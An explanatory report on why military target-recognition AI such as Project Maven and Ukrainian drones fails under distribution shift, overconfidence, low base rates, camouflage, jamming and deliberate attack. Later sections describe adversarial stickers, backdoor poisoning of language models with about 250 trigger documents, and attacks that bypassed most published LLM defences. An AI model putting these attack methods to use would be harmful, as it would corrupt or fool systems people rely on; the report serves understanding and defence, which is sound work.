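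The Navy's programme for medium-sized uncrewed ships leaves little time for trials. In late May 2026 the Navy selected seven companies for tests at sea, and on 29 September it announced contracts with three firms for 30 vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Even if testing began at once, a single prototype could complete at most four month-long voyages before the announcement, and four flawless voyages would demonstrate a reliability of 47%. A company with older prototypes, such as Leidos, can also count their earlier voyages if the ship it sells is similar enough to those prototypes.

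## Why target recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

Recognition models make errors, such as labeling a bus as a missile launcher, much more often when the camera angle, landscape or weather differs from the training images. The model keeps running as usual after such an error, and its confidence score may not indicate the error.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes a grid of numbers for brightness and colour and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "launcher", "truck" and "building". The scores also depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Developers start with random weights and images that people have labelled. For each image, a training program compares the classifier's output with the human label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After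 many rounds, the classifier labels most of the training images correctly.

Training strengthens any pattern that goes along with the right label, even an incidental one, because no step in the process defines a launcher. Suppose that in a collection of a thousand images every launcher stands on sand and every truck on a road. A model could label all of them correctly from the colour of the ground. Developers normally set some images aside to test the finished model, but if those come from the same collection, a model that relies on ground colour will score 100% on them too. The fault appears only when the model has to label a launcher on a road, which it mistakes for a truck.

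This may partly explain why Maven's models did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cites the change in background, with people walking in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. But Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the background can't fully explain the drop in performance.

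### Why confidence stays high when the answer is wrong

Many classifiers turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores for the labels, the confidence in label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for "launcher" and 1 each for "truck" and "building". Then exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 / 60.0, or 91%. Now suppose the image shows a fishing boat, which isn't on the list, and the scores are −6, −9 and −9. All three are very low, but the formula depends only on the differences between them, so the output is again "launcher, 91%". The percentages have to add up to 100, and none is reserved for unfamiliar objects.

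Some detectors add a "background" label or score each label separately. This helps, but the model also learns what counts as background from training images, which may not have included fishing boats.

Training also tends to push confidence up. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. It is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the error by raising confidence on images that the model already labels correctly.

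A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% are right. Engineers can check this on test images and rescale the scores to match the model's measured accuracy. The correction is reliable only for images like the ones they checked, so it may fail in the same conditions where the model fails, such as snow or jungle.

### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target recognition program learned from one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then had to identify several missiles using a second sensor that viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but according to Simpson "it was confident that it was right 90 percent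 of the time".

The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers during the test it failed, not its accuracy in an earlier test. The program had performed well under the original conditions, but Simpson gave no figure for that, so we don't know how far its accuracy fell. In the failed test, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 65 percentage points. If most of the individual confidence scores were near 90%, an operator who trusted only answers above 80% would have had little protection from errors.

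At least three things changed between training and use: the sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle. Simpson's account doesn't separate their effects. The change in angle alone could greatly reduce accuracy, because a missile that shows its whole length from the side may look like a short stripe from above. The program could have learned a sensible outline and failed because that outline was no longer visible. It need not have relied on an irrelevant cue such as the colour of the ground.

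Simpson said the algorithm was not at fault because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. Better data would probably have raised the accuracy, but the design was also flawed, because it gave 90% confidence on images unlike any it had learned from.

The test covered one experimental program five years ago, and the published account gives no sample size, so we can infer little from it about the accuracy of current Air Force models. It is still good evidence that the mechanism occurs with real military data, especially because Simpson had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure by his own service. He didn't conclude that the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition.

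### Why military training data are scarce and one-sided

An army can't film Russian or Chinese air defence missiles from every side in every season, because their owners hide them. A driverless car company, by contrast, can film more streets by sending out more cars. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the latest dataset from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate.

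Armies have plenty of images of the places they have flown over, which for the United States long meant dry country. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that the first Maven models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and much of the other early footage came from the Middle East. War also changes what objects look like. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms failed to tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they couldn't assess battle damage. Camouflage and decoys also make targets harder to recognize.

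Even the data that a force collects may never reach a training program. The Maven team found several years of drone video in cupboards but could not use it with current systems. When the team wanted to build an algorithm to find submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI project, who said in 2024 that the Army's data were scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape".

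Labelling is slow, dull work. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, that is 167 hours, or about four weeks for one person. Maven's leaders first tried volunteers from the armed services, but their labels were inconsistent, and they sometimes scrawled swear words on the pictures in frustration. Maven then turned to companies, with mixed results. The agency that runs part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, which suggests it takes the problem seriously.

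Developers can also generate synthetic images from real ones. These are useful for foreseeable changes, such as an overhead view of a missile already photographed from the side. They are less useful for a new weapon, since the artist or program has to guess the details that matter.

### What the published figures for Maven show

The most quoted accuracy figure for Maven, about 60% against 84% for human analysts, comes from an article Manson published in Bloomberg Businessweek in February 2024. The article also reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Manson recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she had seen an unclassified demonstration by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023. The accuracy figures are more than two years old and shouldn't be presented as Maven's current performance.

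Older and newer publications give other figures. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report by the news site Defense One from the first combat trials, which began in December 2017. Manson's book and her interviews about it came out in 2026.

| Conditions | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, after a week | About 80% | Trajectory |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
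| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%; human analysts 84% | Bloomberg Businessweek, 2024 |

The table doesn't establish a trend, because the tests involved different objects and places, and the published accounts define "accuracy" differently, if at all. Even the newest publications describe events that are several years old. Manson's most recent assessment concerns algorithms for recognising Chinese ships. She says their accuracy is not where anyone would want it, despite an enormous amount of data, but gives no percentage. No accuracy figure for Maven in the 2026 war against Iran appears to be public.

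Despite the 80% from the first trials, soldiers in Somalia had a poor experience with the algorithms of that period. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. They also examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. A high recognition rate can still produce a useless display. In video that runs at 30 frames a second, a program that recognises a man in 80% of frames misses him in six frames every second.

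The comparison with humans is weak too. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure comes from one corps and leaves out speed, which was the reason for building Maven. In one test on old footage, Maven took under a second to detect a shepherd walking towards the site of a planned strike, while a human analyst had taken 40 seconds. A machine with a lower score may still find things that a tired person misses.

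Detecting an object is also different from identifying it. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, a test of vehicle detection would have counted Maven's result as a success.

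Advocates and critics disagree about whether Maven has made targeting more accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls Maven the clearest example of automatic recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. But ARI gives no accuracy figure, and the study it cites for Maven's speed dates from June 2016, ten months before the project began. Shabibi finds no evidence of an improvement, which is a fair description of the public record. But the military keeps secret which strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that Maven made targeting worse.

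### Why most alarms can be false

A model that scores well can still produce mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. The share of examined objects that are targets is called the base rate. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a model examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. That gives 90 true alarms and, because there are 9,900 other objects, 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 alarms are right.

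With b for the base rate, d for the share of targets that the model detects and f for the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the first model and to three others, with a base rate of 1% throughout.

| Launchers found | Other objects wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
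|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90 | About 50 | 65% |

Finding every launcher hardly makes an alarm more reliable, but cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes it much more so. A commander therefore can't judge how far to trust an alarm from a figure such as Maven's 60% without also knowing the false alarm rate and how common the targets are.

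A high accuracy figure can hide all this. The first model in the table labels 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could call it 95% accurate. A program that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 launchers and still be 99% accurate by the same measure.

One figure suggests that false alarms have been a burden in practice. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area 20 kilometres by 20 would contain 4,000 incorrect detections, and an analyst who spent 72 seconds on each would need 80 hours to dismiss them all.

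An analyst can check a model's alarms before anyone orders a strike. In the first example, the model cuts the number of objects the analyst must check from 10,000 to 585 and misses only ten launchers. This saving may be the best argument for using an imperfect model, but it depends on somebody having the time and information to sort the 90 launchers from the 495 false alarms. If a weapon acts on alarms by itself, nobody does that sorting, and false alarms can lead to strikes on the wrong objects.

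### Retraining and extra sensors

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on images from the place where it has to work. Maven's users did this in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Manson describes in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover.

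This is good evidence that the failure could be fixed, but weaker evidence of how completely it was fixed, because Manson doesn't say what level the scores reached, and the ten false detections per square kilometre came later. The users also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

Retraining can also come too late. The new images were available because the enemy had already arrived, and tanks queuing on a road are unusually easy to photograph. Manson notes that recovery took time, and that an army would most want its AI to work in the opening days of a war. Each retrained model also needs new tests. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates another. When engineers trained driverless cars on crash data, for example, the cars learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

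Collecting the images before a war avoids some of the delay. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But nobody can photograph in advance how ships will look after a week of fighting. A drop of sea spray on the lens can also interrupt the tracking if a drone boat has only one camera.

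Another option is to combine sensors, so that a radar and a camera must both flag an object before the system raises an alarm. This should remove many false alarms. Suppose that each sensor finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, as in the first example, and that their errors are independent. Then 81 launchers and about 25 other objects pass both checks, so about 77% of the alarms are right instead of 15%, but the system misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

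The weak assumption in this calculation is that the sensors fail independently. A camera and a thermal sensor may both perform poorly in the same fog, and if they always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. The best pairs of sensors work on different physical principles and fail in different weather.

Extra sensors also add weight and use power. Steckler reports that even the best object detection models that can run on a drone perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. The cheap drones that dominate the war in Ukraine can't carry as many sensors or as big a computer as large, expensive aircraft can.

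### Restricting use and detecting the unfamiliar

An army can also keep a model away from conditions in which it fails. Military planners told Manson that in a war with China, the United States would declare a section of the sea a war zone and give merchant ships time to leave. Algorithms would then only need to detect that something was in the zone, without identifying it. A shot that missed would also be likely to hit water rather than civilians, as it might in a city.

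This could work by raising the base rate of hostile objects. If the warning clears out enough civilian traffic that half of the remaining 10,000 objects are hostile, the first model produces 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones. About 95% of its alarms are then right, although the model hasn't changed.

The gain depends entirely on the sea being as empty of bystanders as the planners assume. The crew of a fishing boat with a broken radio may not hear the warning. American ships would be in the zone too, and Manson notes that commanders would have to be very careful not to hit their own side. The same policy would be much harder to defend in a city, because a declaration would not remove the civilians.

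Restricting what the software does may be more practical than restricting where it is used. On some drones in Ukraine, the pilot chooses a target and software keeps the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact, which is easier than searching a landscape for a target. Steckler cites a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The strikes were still imprecise, but the increase shows that fallible software can do far better than a pilot with a jammed radio link.

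A force has to know where each model works before it can write sensible restrictions. ARI wants Congress to require a model card for every AI system before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would state the system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The idea is good, but somebody has to provide accurate information. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the analytical tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be in the field. She writes that some programmes have excellent measurements of their own, but that these don't give the whole department a method.

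The last remedy is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and either withholds the answer or warns the operator. The simplest version needs no machine learning. In the Air Force test, the engineers knew which sensor they were using and roughly where it was pointing, so a rule that withheld answers for any viewing angle absent from the training data would have caught the problem.

When a change doesn't appear in a sensor's settings, engineers can look for it by comparing the model's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images, and flagging the image if the difference is too large. They can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Both methods need a threshold, and setting it to catch more unfamiliar images means rejecting more ordinary ones. ARI maintains that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on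 to catch such failures consistently in real time. A monitor therefore shouldn't be the only safeguard, but one that catches most unfamiliar images is still better than none.

However, a monitor doesn't restore the system's ability to recognize targets. In the Ukrainian snow of 2022, a good monitor would have warned analysts that Maven's output was unreliable, but they would still have had to find the tanks themselves. A monitor can also reject what a commander most wants to see, such as a new enemy launcher, because it is unfamiliar. A drone can hand the decision to a pilot fairly easily when they are in radio contact, but not when jamming forces it to operate alone.

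### Where recognition is easier

This kind of brittleness depends on how hard the surroundings are to perceive. Israel's Iron Dome, which tracks incoming rockets and launches interceptors at those heading for populated areas, has reportedly stopped 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, according to Kuntz. Its surroundings are easier to perceive because the sky is much less cluttered than a forest and few civilian objects fly like a rocket. Her warning about Iron Dome is that enough missiles at once would overwhelm it.

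In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human control, and answer the objection that such agents would be too brittle to work. A drone has to infer from pixels what is in front of it, but a software agent has much less to interpret, because computers exchange data in packets that follow published rules and have headers with labelled fields. Dubber and Lazar also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 and together caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt.

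The point about perception is persuasive, because snow doesn't affect network data and a packet looks the same in the Philippines as in Afghanistan. The example of the two worms is less helpful. It shows that simple software can do great damage, but not that it can hit the right target, and an attacker who doesn't care what breaks hardly needs target recognition.

A military that does care still faces a different recognition problem in cyberspace. A header gives a computer's address but not whether it runs a radar station or a hospital, and defenders can send false data. Dubber and Lazar accept that the objection about fragility "cannot be dismissed", but believe an agent could cause a catastrophe once it passed a basic level of robustness.

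## How enemies deceive and disrupt military AI

An enemy can deliberately cause the kind of recognition errors that snow and jungle cause by accident, by painting a truck, building a decoy, or planting false data where a developer will collect it. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link. The war in Ukraine has produced plenty of evidence on camouflage and jamming, but the evidence on the more technical attacks comes almost entirely from laboratories and civilian roads.

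### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to an opponent

Suppose a classifier has to recognise trucks with 20 kinds of cover, all equally common in the test images. It recognises 19 kinds every time and always misses the twentieth, a patterned tarpaulin, so its accuracy is 95%. If drivers choose covers without thinking about drones, it will find about 95% of trucks in the field too. But an enemy who knows that the classifier misses the tarpaulin will put it on every truck, and the accuracy will drop to zero although the model hasn't changed.

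An ordinary test estimates the average error, E[err(x)], over conditions x that occur by chance. Against an opponent, the relevant quantity is

E[max over s in S of err(s(x))]

where S is the set of disguises that the enemy can afford, including no disguise at all. This second number is never lower than the first, and it can be as high as 100% when the first is close to zero. Testing more ordinary images makes the estimate of the first number more precise but leaves the second unknown.

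An enemy who doesn't know the weak spot has to search for it. Trying the 20 covers in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average, and the enemy may lose a truck on each failed attempt. With a copy of the model, the enemy can run the search on a computer without risking any trucks. Enemies can capture such copies. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software for this reason.

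### Camouflage and decoys

The best-known field trial involved eight US Marines. Steckler alludes to it, and Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines had to reach the system without being detected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

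The zero-failure formula used earlier for drone boats gives a success rate of at least 69% for eight successes in eight attempts. That calculation is generous to the Marines, because they could copy each other's ideas and a system trained on six days of walking was easy to fool. The trial is more useful for showing how human and machine errors differ, since almost any human guard would have noticed the box.

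In 2023, photographs showed valuable Russian aircraft with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some models, but she gave no figures and didn't prove that any missile missed because of the tyres.

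Russian trucks with zebra stripes appeared in the early summer of 2026, after Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply roads. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the classifier learned from. This is an example of the distribution shift described in the previous section. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, though the Russians can then change the stripes. A later photograph already showed a truck with black and white swirls.

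Defence Express, a Ukrainian military publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, doubts that the stripes have much effect. Human operators still take part in the decision to strike, and a person watching through a thermal camera may not see the paint. This objection is strong for drones whose operators search the road themselves, but weaker if operators rely on software to point out trucks, because they may never look closely at a truck the software misses.

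Nobody seems to have measured whether the stripes protect trucks. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, so there is data for comparing striped and unstriped trucks. For example, if a fifth of the trucks on a road had stripes but only a twentieth of the wrecks did, the paint would probably be helping, unless the striped trucks also drove at safer times.

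Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He has no obvious reason to understate what such software can do, so his statement is more credible than a boast would be. But it comes without a count of targets, and it's unclear how anyone would count the ones that both the software and humans missed. Camouflage also hides vehicles from people, so we can't tell from his figure how much worse the software is than a person.

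Russia's software may have the same problem. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that combat footage of the Russian Lancet-3 drone showed hits on some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show it attacking camouflaged targets. This is weak evidence, since armies choose which clips to release.

Decoys, by contrast, are meant to attract attacks. Suppose an army fields 100 launchers and 300 decoys that the software can't tell from real launchers. Only a quarter of the drones sent against them will then be aimed at a real launcher. If each drone costs $6,000, as the American-made Hornet reportedly does, the cost of attacking one real launcher rises to $24,000. If the decoys are cheap enough, they are worth using even if all of them are eventually destroyed.

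Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its software can distinguish decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The ministry gives no error rate. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition but also presents AI as a way to identify them. Both can be true, depending on the decoy. A thermal camera should easily reject an unheated inflatable tank, but one with a heater inside may be harder to reject.

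### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an object, signal or text that someone has altered to make a model err. Zebra stripes loosely fit this definition, but in laboratory research a computer usually designs the alteration. Much laboratory work on camouflage therefore involves adversarial inputs too.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. To construct an adversarial input, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why tiny changes can be enough. A very simple model might multiply each of a million brightness values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. If random noise shifts each brightness value by 0.01 up or down, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If an opponent chooses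 the direction of each shift to match the sign of its weight, the shifts all add up, and the score moves by 10, a thousand times as much. Testing the model with random noise would therefore not reveal this weakness.

In the physical world, an opponent can't set individual pixels, and a printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a different sign they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But the classifier was their own research model, not a product, and they had full access to it.

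In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeated such attacks on the sign recognition built into commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars, but most did not carry over from one system to another, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign once the software has detected it, so missing it in a few later frames makes no difference.

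A pattern that is very effective on single images may be much less effective against a system that processes video and remembers earlier frames. If the pattern hides a sign in 85% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of hiding it in ten frames in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The true chance would be higher because consecutive frames look alike, which makes real errors correlated.

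The car experiments resemble military conditions in that they used real objects, moving cameras and, in the later study, finished products whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. But a traffic sign is flat and faces the driver from beside the road, whereas a drone may approach a truck from any direction, and the truck may be covered in mud. An army can also keep its drone software off the market, so an enemy can't buy a copy to practise on. On the other hand, a military classifier has to recognise vehicles that their owners keep modifying, while the appearance of traffic signs is fixed by law. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a computer-designed pattern defeating a weapon in war.

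### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also interfere before the model exists by planting false or misleading examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, and ordinary tests should reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase or marking. Testing the model on 10,000 images without the trigger would reveal no extra errors.

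*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes one of the largest experiments on poisoning training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

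If a few hundred documents are enough for an attack, a large dataset offers little protection. Before this experiment, it was natural to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. The result matters for the armed forces because the chatbots on GenAI.mil come from companies that train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet.

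However, the experiment only partly resembles a military attack. Gibberish is harmless and obvious, and the experiment didn't show that 250 documents could make a chatbot misidentify a ship's cargo convincingly. The commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through further training before release. An attacker would also need to get the trigger into a soldier's question or a file the chatbot reads.

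Drone software may be easier to poison in one respect. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies often train small models on small datasets, partly drawn from social media, where anyone can post images. In a set of 10,000 images, 250 bad ones would make up 2.5%. But a person can look through 10,000 images in a few days, which would be impossible with billions of pages of text. Ukraine's defence ministry also lets companies train on vetted military data in a protected environment, which gives outsiders fewer ways in. ARI lists poisoning among the methods adversaries will use, but there appears to be no public record of a confirmed wartime case or of a field trial with a weapon. A successful backdoor would be hard to recognise afterwards, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

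### Jamming

Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, or from the satellites it uses to find its position, without deceiving the AI model on board. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the drone can't pick out the real signal. Spoofing is a related method in which the enemy sends a false navigation signal that makes the drone miscalculate its position.

There is far more wartime evidence on jamming than on the other three routes. The American company Skydio sent its X2 drone to Ukraine, where it struggled because it used fixed radio frequencies. The design followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they had warned of the problem. They made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and built a successor, the X10D, that resists jamming and can navigate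 without satellites. The early Altius drones had trouble similar to the X2's.

Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has complained that Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. Testing one drone against one jammer on an empty range would not have revealed this problem.

The United States expects the same conditions in its own future wars. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most operations. If he is right, a system that works only with a good link is brittle in the sense defined at the start, because it will often lack the conditions it needs to work.

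### How a drone can finish its attack without a radio link

Onboard AI is also the most promising way to counter jamming, which is the best argument against treating the technology simply as a weakness. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine turned to image recognition on drones from about mid-2023 largely because electronic warfare kept the drones from reaching their targets.

Without AI, a pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and every correction travels over the radio. The video can arrive two or three seconds late. In two seconds, a truck going 64 kilometres an hour moves about 36 metres. The link usually gets worse as the drone descends, because hills and buildings block the signal and many valuable targets carry small jammers. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link just when steering must be most precise.

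With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target and marks it while the link still works. A small computer then tracks the marked object by comparing each new camera image with the last, and steers the drone towards it. Jamming the link after that has no effect, because the drone no longer uses it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose system takes over for the last 500 metres, demonstrated this to an NPR reporter (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The pilot locked on to an old car driving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car. The reporter saw one successful flight in a field, and the account mentions no jammer, so the demonstration confirms that the mechanism works but not how often it succeeds.

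Camouflage paint matters less at this stage, because the pilot has already identified the truck. Zebra stripes might even help the software follow it, since a striped truck stands out from the road.

Drones can also reach the target area without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. Russia's V2U drone does this too, matching its camera images to stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

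The best public figures on hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. The figures cover the period up to about the end of 2024.

| Kind of mission | Share that succeeds | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap drones that a pilot steers to the end | 10–15% | Frontline operators, in interviews |
| The same, with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Frontline operators, in interviews |
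| Drones without autonomous navigation | About 10–20% | CSIS's summary |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | About 70–80% | CSIS's summary |

CSIS adds that the guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a drone that succeeds 12% of the time needs 8.3 attempts on average and one that succeeds 75% of the time needs 1.3. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both sets of figures probably come from the same kind of interviews. CSIS also describes the gain as "three to four times", although going from 10% to 80% would be eight times.

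Nobody outside the war effort appears to have checked the 70–80% figure, and the summary doesn't give the number of missions. Guided drones were rare at the time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of nearly 2 million drones. If the best units received them first, the fair comparison is with skilled pilots, and the improvement shrinks to between 1.4 and 2.7 times. "Success" is also loosely defined, since CSIS says the guided drones arrive within a reasonable radius of the target and may not hit a tank where it is vulnerable. Even a 1.4-fold gain would be worth having from a module that costs $50 to $100.

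Matviyuk's "less than half" refers to finding targets and the CSIS figures refer to reaching them, so the two are compatible. A fully autonomous drone has to do both. If it finds half of the targets and reaches 75% of those, it reaches about 38% of all targets, which is roughly what a skilled pilot achieves by hand.

Full autonomy also removes the person who could stop a mistaken attack. In July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators found no communication antennas on the drones they examined, so there was no signal to jam and no way to call the drones back. They believe the one at the petrol station selected propane tanks as its target. ARI regards lost communications as both the strongest argument for autonomy and the situation in which autonomous systems' errors are most dangerous. Terminal guidance avoids part of this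 problem, because a human chooses the target and can call off the attack until the last few seconds.

Besides using AI, both sides get around jammers by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. Wire guidance is decades old, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers probably adopted it to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

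### Does attack always beat defence?

Research on adversarial inputs gives some support to the view that whoever attacks a model always wins. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference. They defeated six completely and one partially. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The developers had usually tested against existing attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues designed theirs after studying each defence.

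*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image, so attackers cannot always succeed. The defence classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and picks the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no change below a certain size can alter the result. On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories, the method guaranteed the correct label for 49% of images against changes up to a size of 0.5.

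The guarantee is real, but it covers only tiny changes. A change of size 0.5 is equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range. Repainting a truck so that 1,000 pixels turn from black to white is a change of about 55, more than 100 times larger. The defence would stop an opponent who can make only faint changes to a digital image, but it offers no guarantee against one who can repaint the truck.

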